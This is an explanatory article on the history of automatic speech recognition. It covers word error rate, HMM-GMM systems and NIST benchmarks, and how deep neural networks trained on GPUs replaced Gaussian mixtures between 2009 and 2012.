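# Deep neural networks in speech recognition and the acceleration of machine learning since the 2010s

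## Speech recognition before 2010 and how its progress was measured

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts spoken language into text. From the late 1980s until about 2010, nearly all leading systems combined two statistical models, a hidden Markov model (HMM) and a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). The HMM treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, and the GMM uses a weighted sum of bell curves to score how well each slice of sound fits each state. Between 2009 and 2012, several research groups replaced the GMMs with deep neural networks and trained them on graphics processors, chips originally designed for video games. Errors fell sharply, and the same approach soon set records in image recognition and other tasks.

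Published test results only partly support the common account that speech recognition stalled for most of the 2000s until neural networks restarted progress. The results are easy to misread without knowing how researchers scored the systems.

### Word error rate

The usual measure is the word error rate (WER). A person first writes out what the speaker actually said, which gives the reference transcript. A scoring program then lines up the recogniser's output with the reference in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the reference,

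WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "we went to the lake last summer" and the recogniser outputs "we want to lake last summer too". It has substituted "want" for "went", deleted "the" and inserted "too". That is three errors for seven spoken words, a word error rate (WER) of 43%. All errors count equally, so losing "the" raises the WER as much as losing "lake" would have.

N counts only the words the speaker said, but a recogniser can add any number of extra words, so the WER can exceed 100%. If the speaker says "no" and the output is "oh no way", the WER is 200%. Extra words also raise the WER above the share of the speaker's words that the system gets wrong or leaves out. In the official results of a March 2000 test, NIST (2000), the US standards institute, reported that the winning system got 77.1% of the words right and had a WER of 25.4%. The two figures add up to more than 100%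 because the system also inserted words, equal to 2.5% of the number in the reference.

Error rates from different tests cannot be compared directly. *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*, by Hain, Woodland and colleagues at Cambridge University, reports that the same system scored 35.0% on the telephone calls from the 1998 test, a higher error rate than on the 2000 set. The team suggested that the speakers in part of the 2000 set stumbled less and that the recordings were cleaner. On the 1998 calls, the team had cut its error rate from 39.5% to 35.0% in the eighteen months between the tests, an 11% relative error reduction (the fall as a share of the old rate). At that pace, it would have taken about four years of research to reduce the error rate by as much as the difference between the two sets of recordings.

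Even a perfect recogniser would not have an error rate of zero, because human transcribers disagree about mumbled and overlapping words. Woodland (2004), in *EARS STT Overview*, presented a proposal to score only the stretches where two independent human transcripts agree.

### How the older recogniser worked

The program first cut the sound into overlapping frames. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) describes a window about 25 milliseconds wide that moved along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds, giving a hundred frames for each second of speech.

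For each frame, the recogniser computed features, a short list of numbers summarising how much energy the sound has at different frequencies. The Cambridge system used 13 of these, plus each one's rate of change and how fast that rate was changing, for 39 numbers per frame. Researchers deliberately discarded much of the raw signal this way because Gaussian mixtures worked better on the compressed features than on the full spectrum.

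A pronouncing dictionary broke each word into phones, the basic sounds of the language. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes a recogniser with 45 phones, each with three HMM states in sequence, roughly its beginning, middle and end. The HMM assigns a probability to staying in a state or moving on, so the same vowel can last five frames or twenty. Because a phone sounds different depending on its neighbours, designers modelled each phone together with the one before and the one after. With 45 phones, that makes about 91,000 combinations, most of them too rare to learn from. Designers therefore merged states that sounded alike, which left the Cambridge group's 2000 system with 6,165 states.

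The GMM then scored every frame against the states. For a frame with features x and a state s, the score is

p(x | s) = Σₘ wₘ N(x; μₘ, Σₘ)

where each N is a bell curve in 39 dimensions with its own centre μₘ and spread Σₘ, and the weights wₘ add up to one. Cambridge used 16 curves per state in 2000, or nearly 100,000 in all. To keep the arithmetic manageable, most systems treated the 39 numbers as uncorrelated within each curve, which they are not; adding more curves made up for some of the damage. Training originally meant adjusting the curves until the correct transcripts made the training recordings as probable as possible. The largest single gain in the 2000 system came from a different target, raising the probability of the correct transcript relative to its plausible rivals. For one version of the models this took the WER on the 1998 calls from 45.1% to 42.7%.

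"Two tickets" and "too tickets" sound the same, so recognisers also used a language model, which gave each word a probability based on the two or three words before it. Researchers built these "n-gram" models mostly by counting word sequences in text. People speak differently on the telephone than in news broadcasts, and the Cambridge group had only a few million words of transcribed telephone conversation to count, compared with 204 million words of broadcast news.

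Finally the program searched for the word sequence W that best explained the whole recording X:

W* = argmax p(X | W) P(W)

The first factor comes from the HMM and GMM, and the second comes from the language model. No computer can try every possible sequence, so the search extended the most promising partial transcripts and dropped the rest. Competition systems repeated this many times with different models. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) describes the group's entry from two years later. That system merged the output of six separate recognition passes and ran about 320 times slower than real time, so it took more than five hours to transcribe one minute of conversation.

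### From read speech to telephone calls

NIST has organised common tests for speech researchers since 1987, many of them for programmes funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It sends every team the same recordings and scores the transcripts they return. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, NIST's own account, reports that whenever error rates got low, programme managers moved the field to something harder.

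From about 1992, the test material was people reading aloud from newswire text such as the Wall Street Journal. Conditions were well controlled, with no hesitations, telephone lines or background music. In 1995 NIST ran a pilot test on a public radio business programme, and the best system got 27% of the words wrong. This encouraged the sponsors to collect a large body of radio and television news. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest word error rate on broadcast news was 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998. IBM had the lowest rate in 1998, but the difference between it and two other teams was not statistically significant.

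Conversation was much harder to transcribe. The standard material was Switchboard, a collection of more than 2,900 telephone calls in which American strangers talked about a set topic. It had been recorded for research on identifying speakers. The first published attempt to transcribe it, in 1993, had a WER of about 78%, but that work was mainly about topics and speakers and used only a small part of the collection for training. In the first full evaluation, in April 1995, the best system reached 43%, according to ISIP, a speech laboratory at Mississippi State University. By autumn 1997, the best teams had reached about 35% on a second batch of Switchboard calls and 54% on CallHome, a companion collection of calls between relatives and close friends.

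The March 2000 test drew on both collections, Switchboard and CallHome. Researchers used its Switchboard part, called Hub5'00-SWB, for nearly two decades, making it the field's closest thing to a fixed benchmark. It is small, though. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* that it contains 2.1 hours of speech from 40 speakers and about 21,400 words, so a tenth of a percentage point in word error rate is about 21 words. The best official result on this part in 2000 was Cambridge's 19.3% word error rate. The same system scored 31.4% on the CallHome part.

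Other teams were far behind. A public-domain recogniser that Sundaram, Ganapathiraju and colleagues entered in the same evaluation scored 43.4% on the Switchboard calls. It used the same basic HMM design as the winning Cambridge system, but it had 80 hours of training speech instead of 265 and lacked many of the refinements. Much of the apparent progress in these years came from patient engineering and more data.

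### Did progress stop in the 2000s?

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner argued in *Rest in Peas* that speech recognition accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels" (Fortner, 2010). Many people outside the field read the essay as an obituary for the technology. Fortner's evidence was NIST's chart of past results. By his reading, accuracy on conversation had peaked at about 80%, compared with as much as 98% for people, and he added that more data and more computing power "made no difference". DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and NIST had stopped testing conversational speech after 2002. People in the industry objected. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply in the trade magazine Speech Technology, called the essay provocative but poorly informed. EconLog (2010) noted another reply, from a commenter named Jeff Foley, who argued that progress was continuing.

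The objectors were right about the early part of the decade. In 2002 DARPA began a programme called EARS (Effective Affordable Reusable Speech-to-Text), which aimed to cut errors on telephone conversation fivefold in five years. Its organisers set aside a fixed "progress" test and withheld the reference transcripts so that teams could not tune their systems to it. By 2004 a joint American and French team had cut the error rate on that test to 13.5%, as reported in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005). The table gives this result and three others in which researchers scored an older and a newer system on the same recordings.

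| Recordings | Earlier WER | Later WER | Relative reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 telephone test | 39.5% (1998) | 35.0% (2000) | 11% | Hain and colleagues |
| Hub5'00-SWB | 19.3% (2000) | 16.4% (2002) | 15% | Hain and colleagues |
| EARS progress test, telephone | 27.8% (2002) | 13.5% (2004) | 51% | Woodland; Prasad and colleagues |
| 2003 telephone test | 20.4% (2003) | 16.1% (2004) | 21% | Chen and colleagues |

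Two of these rows somewhat overstate the improvement. The Cambridge group had access to the Hub5'00-SWB recordings while developing its 2002 recogniser. The EARS baseline of 27.8% came from the contractor BBN's 2002 systems, but Cambridge had the most accurate recogniser in NIST's evaluation that year, so part of the first year's drop was the gap between BBN and Cambridge. The last row is less affected by these problems because its starting point was the most accurate system of the 2003 evaluation, and errors still fell by a fifth in a year. All the gains on the EARS and 2003 tests came after 2001, when accuracy had supposedly stopped improving, and were made with systems that used Gaussian mixtures.

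More training data could also reduce errors. When Chen and colleagues increased their training material from 360 to 2,100 hours of conversation, the WER of one system fell from 30.2% to 25.9%. They attributed about half of that drop to the language model and half to the acoustic model, which scores sounds.

Fortner's date for the last test was wrong too. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists tests of English telephone conversation in 2003 and October 2004. But he had a point about the years that followed. The evaluations of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered only meetings, which are harder because several people talk in one room, often far from the microphone. EARS had ended, and its targets of 10% for 2005 and 5.6% for 2007 became irrelevant. Saon and colleagues at IBM later placed the peak of GMM technology in 2004, when the company's system scored 15.2% on that year's test.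 If there was a plateau, it ran from about 2005 to 2009, and the evidence for it is mostly a lack of official results. The field had changed tests again, as it had with read speech and the news, but this time the old task was far from solved.

The choice of scale also affects how large an improvement looks. A fall in WER from 20% to 16% removes a fifth of the mistakes, but the equivalent rise in accuracy, from 80% to 84%, hardly shows on a chart that runs from 0 to 100. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, argues that, in general, progress that slows on one measure is speeding up on some other. She also found that several kinds of machine learning had steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy over recent decades, which is the pattern Fortner saw.

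The pessimists' case was strongest for everyday use. Saon and colleagues cite an estimated WER of about 4% for human transcribers on Switchboard, so the best machines of 2004 were still making three or four times as many errors as people. They also performed poorly on unfamiliar material. In *Evolution of the Performance of Automatic Speech Recognition Algorithms*, Zweig tested recognisers built for one kind of telephone speech on another and called them brittle. An ISIP slide from about 2000 gives the rule of thumb that performance in the field is two to four times worse than in an evaluation. By that rule, a system with a 15% WER on the test could get 30% to 60% of a customer's words wrong. This weakness persisted after Gaussian mixtures fell out of use. Van Esch, Flynn and Golik (2021) reported that systems with impressive benchmark scores still had difficulty performing as well in other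 uses.

### The neural networks of 1990

A neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the network produces the right outputs. A deep network has more than one layer of units between input and output.

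A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many identical arithmetic operations at once. This suits it to training neural networks, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Huang, Baker and Reddy credit GPUs with making it practical to train even modestly sized deep networks for speech.

Both the networks and the idea of joining them to an HMM predated 2009. Around 1990, Nelson Morgan and others trained networks with a single hidden layer to score frames in place of the Gaussian mixture. The results were respectable but not good enough to make people switch. ISIP records that at a 1996 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University, a group using a hybrid of this kind reduced the Switchboard error rate from 64.9% to 59%, while two other groups started from conventional systems with error rates of about 46%.

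Computing was a large part of the difficulty with neural networks. Training a GMM mostly means adding up statistics over frames, and a laboratory can divide that sum among all its machines. One pass of IBM's training over 2,000 hours of speech took about 80 processor-days, which 80 processors could finish in a day. A network usually updates its weights after every small batch of examples, and each batch needs the weights from the previous one, so the work is much harder to divide. On the processors of the 1990s, this kept networks and their training sets small. Meanwhile, GMM systems kept improving through better training criteria and methods for adapting to each speaker, many of which researchers had designed specifically for Gaussians. By the mid-2000s, researchers were using neural networks in a supporting role, to transform the features before a GMM scored them, and Chen and colleagues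 described such methods as increasingly successful.

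## How a deep network replaced the Gaussian mixture

The recognisers that set records between 2009 and 2012 differed from older ones mainly in using a deep neural network (DNN) to score sound against HMM states. They kept the HMM, the pronouncing dictionary, the language model and the search. This combination, called a DNN-HMM hybrid, needed little new software. *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012) describes storing each HMM state as a dummy Gaussian that held only an index number. Wherever the old program would have computed a Gaussian's score, the new one looked up the network's output.

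### From eleven frames to a probability

A typical network took in 11 frames at once: the current frame, the five before it and the five after it. At 39 numbers per frame, that makes 429 inputs covering about an eighth of a second of sound. For unit j in the first hidden layer, with inputs yᵢ, weights wᵢⱼ and a constant bⱼ, the nonlinear function squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1:

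yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ)), where xⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ yᵢ wᵢⱼ

The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on upwards. The network that Microsoft built for Switchboard in 2011 had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. Above them was an output layer with one unit for each of 9,304 context-dependent HMM states, which represent part of a phone in the company of particular neighbours. The softmax function turns the totals z of these output units into probabilities:

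p(s | x) = exp(zₛ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The network's outputs are all positive and sum to one. Such a network has about 45 million weights, more than 40% of which lead into the output layer. The recogniser repeats the whole calculation for every frame.

To train the network, researchers needed to know the right state for every frame. Nobody labels speech that finely by hand, and the 309 hours of calls in the Switchboard training set contain about 111 million frames. Instead they used a finished GMM system. Given the written transcript of a recording, the GMM system worked out which frames most probably belonged to which states, a procedure known as forced alignment. Training then reduced a cost, the cross-entropy, which for a single frame is

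C = −log p(correct state | x)

The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct state a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives that state only 0.01. The backpropagation algorithm starts at the output layer and works down, computing how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Dahl and colleagues updated the weights after every 256 frames.

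Every hybrid of this kind therefore began with a complete GMM recogniser, whose quality affected the network's accuracy. When Dahl and colleagues took their labels from a better GMM system, accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. They gained a little more by realigning the training speech with the finished hybrid and training again.

### From a probability to a score

The HMM needs p(x | s), the probability of the sound given the state, which is what the Gaussian mixture supplied. The network supplies the reverse, p(s | x), the probability of the state given the sound. Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014), in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, use Bayes' rule to get from one to the other:

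p(x | s) = p(s | x) p(x) / p(s)

The term p(s) is the state's frequency, and researchers can estimate it by counting what share of the training frames belongs to that state. Nobody can easily estimate p(x), the probability of hearing exactly this sound. But p(x) is the same whichever state the frame belongs to, so it multiplies the score of every candidate transcript equally and cannot change which one wins. Without it, the score is

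p(s | x) / p(s)

Suppose silence makes up 20% of the training frames and one particular state of the sound "t" makes up 0.02%. For some unclear frame, the network gives silence a probability of 0.5 and the "t" state 0.01, so silence is fifty times as probable. Dividing each probability by the state's share of the training frames gives silence a score of 2.5 and the "t" state a score of 50. The network gave silence a high probability partly because silence is common, but the HMM and the language model already account for which states are likely to come next. Without the division, the recogniser would count that information twice.

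How much the division matters depends on the recordings. Dahl and colleagues found it very important when the training speech contained long silences, while Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that it appears to have little effect on some tasks. Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) at Google got good results on voice search only after smoothing the frequencies by multiplying their logarithms by a tuned constant (*Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*).

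The hybrids of the early 1990s already used this conversion, but their outputs mostly represented phones without regard to the neighbouring sounds. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) write in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* that researchers long assumed a network could not accurately model thousands of context-dependent states. The newer networks also typically had 10 to 100 times as many weights, according to Maas and colleagues.

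### Why Gaussian mixtures used data poorly

A Gaussian mixture was poorly suited to the same 11 frames of input. Neighbouring frames overlap, so their numbers are strongly correlated, and the usual bell curves could not represent that correlation. A curve that could represent it would need a separate entry for every pair of inputs. With 429 inputs, that is about 92,000 numbers per curve, and the GMM system that Microsoft compared with its Switchboard network had more than 370,000 curves. Designers of GMM systems instead used one frame plus its rates of change, and so lost much of the information in the surrounding sound.

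The other weakness is that each curve learns from only a small part of the data. Mohamed, Hinton and Penn (2012), in *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling*, explain this with a case in which N patterns can occur in the low frequencies and M in the high frequencies, roughly independently. A mixture model assumes that a single curve produced the whole frame, so it needs a curve for every combination, N × M in all. In a neural network many units can be active at once, so some can respond to the low pattern and others to the high one, and N + M detectors are enough. With 20 low patterns and 30 high ones, the mixture needs 600 curves and the network needs 50 detectors. On average, each curve learns from one six-hundredth of the training speech, and each detector for a low pattern learns from one-twentieth. Real frequency bands are only partly independent, so the saving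 in practice is smaller.

Hinton and colleagues make a related geometric argument. A few parameters can describe a set of points lying close to the surface of a sphere, but a mixture needs a great many bell curves to cover that surface. Because people produce speech by varying a fairly small number of things, such as the positions of the tongue and lips, Hinton and colleagues expected speech sounds to lie near a comparatively simple surface within the hundreds of input dimensions. A network could learn such a surface more efficiently than a mixture could.

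Neither argument proves that this is why the networks won. Dahl and colleagues wrote that they hoped deeper models would reduce errors, even if they could not show that the improvement came from avoiding these problems. But there is some direct evidence on correlated inputs. GMM designers usually started with the energy in about 40 frequency bands, known as filter-bank features, and transformed it to remove most of the correlation. When Mohamed and colleagues gave their networks the untransformed features, the phone error rate on a small test was about 1.7 percentage points lower than with the transformed ones.

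The networks were still sensitive to their input features. In the same study, the researchers padded the 39 transformed features with random noise to make 123 inputs, and the error rate of a three-layer network rose from 23.8% to 25.1%. They concluded that the network had difficulty ignoring irrelevant inputs.

### Setting the starting weights

In 2009 few people knew how to train a network with many hidden layers. Backpropagation passes the error signal down layer by layer, and unless the random starting weights have a suitable scale, the signal becomes much too weak or much too strong by the time it reaches the lower layers. A network with millions of weights can also overfit, which means it fits accidental features of its training data and then does badly on new speech.

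Pretraining, which Hinton and others had introduced in 2006, addressed both problems. It set the weights one layer at a time, using sound without any labels, so that each layer first learned to model its own input. The method treats the input v and the hidden units h as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model that assigns an energy to every combination of the two:

E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

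The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), so low-energy combinations are more likely. The formula is for inputs that are either on or off, and the first layer used a variant for continuous numbers. Ideally, training would make real speech as probable as possible under this model, but the exact calculation takes far too long.

Researchers used a shortcut called contrastive divergence. The program feeds in a real stretch of speech and switches each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the input. It then runs the weights in reverse to reconstruct the input from the hidden units, and computes the hidden units once more from the reconstruction. Each weight changes by

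Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

where ε is a small step size and the angle brackets denote averages. A weight grows if its two units are active together more often with real speech than with the reconstruction. When the two averages match, the weight stops changing.

Once the researchers had trained the first layer, they used its outputs as the input for training the second, and so on up the stack. They then added a softmax layer on top and trained the whole network with labels, a stage they called fine-tuning. The stack of pretrained layers is called a "deep belief network", a name that many papers of the time also used for the finished recogniser.

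### TIMIT and Bing voice search

The first good results came from TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences small enough for researchers to try many variations. The task is to identify phones, and results are measured by the phone error rate, which works like the WER but counts phones. In 2009, *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, reported an error rate of 23.0% on the standard test of 24 speakers, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result in its comparison. The network had 183 outputs, three for each of 61 phones, and did not take neighbouring phones into account.

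Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, later called the result only slightly better than that of the best single rival, a model of how sounds flow into one another. But the two systems made very different mistakes, which interested researchers at Microsoft because it suggested that the network was picking up something new.

Later networks did better on TIMIT, but so did Gaussian mixtures. An eight-layer network with filter-bank inputs reached 20.7%, against 21.7% for the best GMM system in the comparison by Hinton and colleagues. *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (2010) reported 20.5% for a network with a different kind of first layer. Few researchers would have abandoned two decades of work on GMMs for a lead of one percentage point on 192 test sentences. Hinton and colleagues also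 cautioned that improvements on TIMIT do not necessarily carry over to large vocabularies and less controlled recordings.

Dahl, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, tried the method on a large vocabulary during an internship at Microsoft. The recordings were spoken queries made in 2008 to the Bing mobile search application, which then handled only businesses and places. Typical queries were "Denny's restaurant" and "oak ridge church". Many recordings included music or other voices, or came over a poor connection. The team used 24 hours of speech for training. They measured accuracy by whole queries instead of words, because the average query was about two words long and a user usually has to repeat the query if one word is recognized incorrectly.

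The hybrid cut the sentence error rate from 36.2% to 30.4%, a 16% relative reduction. About 6% of the queries contained a word missing from the recogniser's dictionary, so no acoustic model could have got them right. Excluding those queries, the relative reduction was 19%. On an ordinary processor, the five-layer network needed 0.67 seconds for each second of speech, not much more than the 0.54 seconds the GMM system needed.

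Dahl and colleagues also tested individual design choices on a separate set of queries, on which the best GMM system got 65.5% right. A network with one hidden layer and plain phone states as outputs got 59.3%. Changing the outputs to 761 context-dependent states raised this to 68.1%, so even a network with one hidden layer could beat the GMM. Increasing the number of hidden layers from one to five raised accuracy to 70.3%. To check that this gain came from depth and not just size, the team built a network with a single layer of about 16,000 units and slightly more weights than the five-layer network, and it got 68.6%. Depth helped, but on this task changing the outputs improved accuracy about four times as much.

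### The Switchboard result

In 2011 Seide, Li and Yu of Microsoft applied the Bing method to telephone conversations. They had 309 hours of training speech, 13 times as much as in the Bing experiment, and 9,304 states instead of 761. The seven-layer hybrid lowered the WER by about a third on two test sets, from 27.4% to 18.5% on calls from NIST's spring 2003 test and from 23.6% to 16.1% on Hub5'00-SWB. The hybrid and the Gaussian-mixture system used the same training calls and language model, and each made a single pass through the recordings without adapting to the speaker.

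The gains held up fairly well on speech that was less like the training calls. Yu and colleagues report that the network made 26% fewer errors than the GMM on voicemail and 28% fewer on teleconferences. Its error rates there, 22.9% and 24.4%, were still much higher than on Hub5'00-SWB.

Hinton and colleagues break down the Switchboard result, starting from the GMM system and building up the network step by step. The last row is for a much more elaborate GMM system from the same Microsoft group.

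| System | Parameters (millions) | WER, Hub5'00-SWB | WER, 2003 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM, 309 hours | 29.4 | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network, one hidden layer, current frame only | 43.6 | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| Adding five frames on each side | 45.1 | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 45.1 | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| After realignment | 45.1 | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| After sparsification | 15.2 | 16.1% | 18.5% |
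| GMM, 2,000 hours, adapted to speakers, several passes | 102.4 | 17.1% | 18.6% |

With one hidden layer and one frame of input, the network made more errors than the GMM it was meant to replace. Adding the neighbouring frames to the input cut its error rate on Hub5'00-SWB by 3.6 percentage points, making it slightly better than the GMM. Rearranging the same number of weights into seven layers cut the error rate by another 5.3 points, the largest gain. Realigning the training speech with the network and training again cut it by a further 0.7 points.

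Sparsification sets the smallest weights to zero and briefly retrains the rest. It could remove two-thirds of the weights without reducing accuracy. The WER fell by 0.3 points, a difference of only about 64 words on this test.

Depth mattered much more here than on the Bing task, possibly because the training set was larger and deeper networks benefit more from extra data, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure. The breakdown also doesn't show the effect of the choice of outputs, because every network in the table used context-dependent states. The Bing experiments give a better idea of that effect.

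The GMM system in the last row trained on 2,000 hours of speech, adapted to each speaker and decoded every recording several times. Its error rate on Hub5'00-SWB was 17.1%. The network's error rate was one point lower on that test and a tenth of a point lower on the 2003 calls, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which GMM system is the baseline. But the network used less than a sixth as much speech, no speaker adaptation and only one decoding pass.

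A smaller experiment also suggests that deep networks used data more efficiently than GMMs. In *Factorized Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Speech Recognition*, Yu, Chen and Deng trained a GMM system and a five-layer hybrid on only 30 hours of Switchboard calls. On Hub5'00-SWB, the GMM system had a word error rate of 34.8% and the hybrid had 25.7%, about two points worse than the GMM system trained on ten times as much speech. The relative reduction of 26% was close to the 28% that the seven-layer network achieved with 309 hours before realignment, so the advantage was similar with both amounts of data.

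### Smaller gains against stronger systems

In 2012, Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reviewed results on five large-vocabulary tasks. The hybrid won on all five, by very different margins. The two Switchboard test sets count as one task here, and the table gives the result for Hub5'00-SWB.

| Task | Training speech for the network | GMM adapted to speakers? | GMM error | Hybrid error | Relative reduction |
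|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (whole queries) | 24 hours | No | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| Switchboard | 309 hours | No | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | about 5,800 hours | No | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | Yes | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | Yes | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The networks gained least where the GMM system had already been adapted to correct for differences between speakers' voices. On broadcast news and YouTube the network received the adapted features too, which made the comparison fair but left less for the network to improve. Deng and colleagues found that speaker-dependent methods gave surprisingly little further benefit to deep networks, probably because the lower layers already evened out many of the differences between speakers. Five tasks are too few to establish that adaptation explains the smaller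 gains, and the YouTube network was also constrained by its output layer, which covered 17,552 states and required so much computation that Jaitly and colleagues used only 1,000 units in most of the hidden layers.

In a separate experiment, IBM researchers used a deep network to produce features for a GMM, rather than to replace the GMM, and trained on 50 hours of broadcast news. Early in development, the WER was 24.8% with ordinary features and 20.6% with the network's. IBM's usual refinements to both versions narrowed the gap from 4.2 percentage points to 1.3, with final scores of 18.8% and 17.5%. With 430 hours of training speech, the final gap was only half a point, 16.0% against 15.5%. Skilled engineers could therefore get much of the network's benefit by other, more laborious means. On this task, the extra training data also lowered the WER more than the network's features did.

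The Google Voice Input result is impressive because the network made fewer errors than the system that had transcribed most of its training data. The application transcribed spoken searches, messages and emails from phones. Most of the training recordings had no human transcript, so the team used high-confidence transcripts from the existing GMM recogniser. That recogniser had been trained on much more speech than the network, but its error rate on the test was 16.0%, compared with the network's 12.3%.

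Gaussian mixtures were still useful, however. Google lowered its error rates further, to 11.8% on Voice Input and 46.2% on YouTube, by combining the network with the old GMM system and using a training method that scored whole utterances instead of single frames. Most of that improvement came from the combination, so the GMM must have been getting some words right that the network got wrong.

### Why pretraining proved dispensable

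In experiments, pretraining contributed less to the networks' success than many researchers had at first believed, and its contribution shrank as training sets grew. On TIMIT, leaving it out raised the phone error rate by about one percentage point. On Bing voice search, it made no real difference to a network with one hidden layer, but raised the accuracy of a two-layer network from 68.2% to 69.6%. On Switchboard, it lowered the WER by less than one point, and by even less in networks with five or more layers.

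Pretraining was attractive partly because it needed no transcripts, so laboratories could in principle use unlimited amounts of cheap recorded speech. A follow-up on the Bing data tested this by adding 24 more hours of speech. Using the extra recordings only for pretraining raised accuracy from 69.6% to 69.8%, while using the same amount of extra labeled speech for fine-tuning raised it to 71.7%.

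By 2013, Deng and colleagues had concluded that with plenty of labelled speech, pretraining mainly gave the starting weights roughly the right scale. Researchers could set that scale more simply by carefully choosing the range of the random weights. They could also train a network with one hidden layer on labelled speech, insert a second layer, train again, and repeat until the network was deep enough. Maas and colleagues reported a year later that networks with random starting weights performed almost identically to pretrained ones.

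Simpler hidden units also helped. A rectified linear unit outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise, and networks built from such units learn faster. *Deep Recurrent Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling* (2015) compared a four-layer network of this kind, without pretraining, with a pretrained network of the older type, using 81 hours of training speech from the Wall Street Journal collection. Their error rates were nearly the same. On the test recordings, the WER was 3.79% without pretraining and 3.81% with it, and on the development recordings it was 6.84% without and 6.68% with. Because the two networks used different units, the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, but it shows that a good recogniser could do without it.

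The early misjudgement is understandable because training was so slow, even on graphics processors, that the first teams could not test which parts of their method mattered. Deng and colleagues admitted that the method had rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses". The 2012 review attributed most of the gain to the neighbouring frames and the context-dependent states, but still recommended pretraining when labelled speech was scarce, as it is for many of the world's languages.

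## What graphics processors added, and the records in other tasks

The first deep speech networks took days or weeks to train on a graphics processor (GPU). Training them on the CPUs of the time would have taken months or years. Hinton and colleagues put the speedup at roughly 10 to 100 times. That speed was just as useful outside speech recognition. In 2012 a network trained on two GPUs won an image recognition contest by such a wide margin that, as Hinton recalls, nearly all computer vision research had switched to neural networks by 2013.

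### Why training is mostly matrix multiplication

A program can compute all the weighted sums in a layer together. In the Switchboard network of 2011, two neighbouring hidden layers of 2,048 units have about 4.2 million weights between them, which form a table, or matrix, of 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. The training program handles frames in batches, so the inputs form a matrix too, with one row per frame. If X holds the inputs and W the weights, the totals for every unit and every frame are

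Z = XW

For a batch of 256 frames, this product takes about 1.1 billion multiplications and about as many additions. The rest of the layer takes far less computation. The program applies the nonlinear function to the totals only about half a million times.

Backpropagation adds two more products of the same size. Let D be the matrix showing how much the loss changes with each total in Z. Then XᵀD shows how to shift the weights, and DWᵀ passes the error signal to the layer below. For each frame, every weight therefore takes part in three multiplications and three additions, or six operations.

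Each entry in a matrix product can be computed independently of the others, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute thousands of them at once. A CPU has only a few cores, and much of its area goes to fast memory and control circuits that help it run all kinds of programs quickly. GPU designers used more of the chip for arithmetic. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, the card used in several early experiments, which had 240 simple cores and could read its own memory at about 100 gigabytes a second.

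GPUs also avoided the difficulty that had prevented training networks on large clusters. A GPU divides the arithmetic within each update, so the updates can still happen one after another.

The main difficulty was moving data. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the card, it took about 20 milliseconds. Only 0.5% of that time was spent on arithmetic, and the rest was spent copying numbers between the computer's memory and the card's. To reduce the copying, they kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent over the training examples occasionally, in large chunks.

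Programming the cards had also become much easier. Until 2007, anyone using a GPU for anything but graphics had to write the calculation as a series of graphics operations. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reports that a few groups did this for small neural networks in 2005, with modest speed-ups. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards that resembles C. The first good results with deep networks in speech came two years later.

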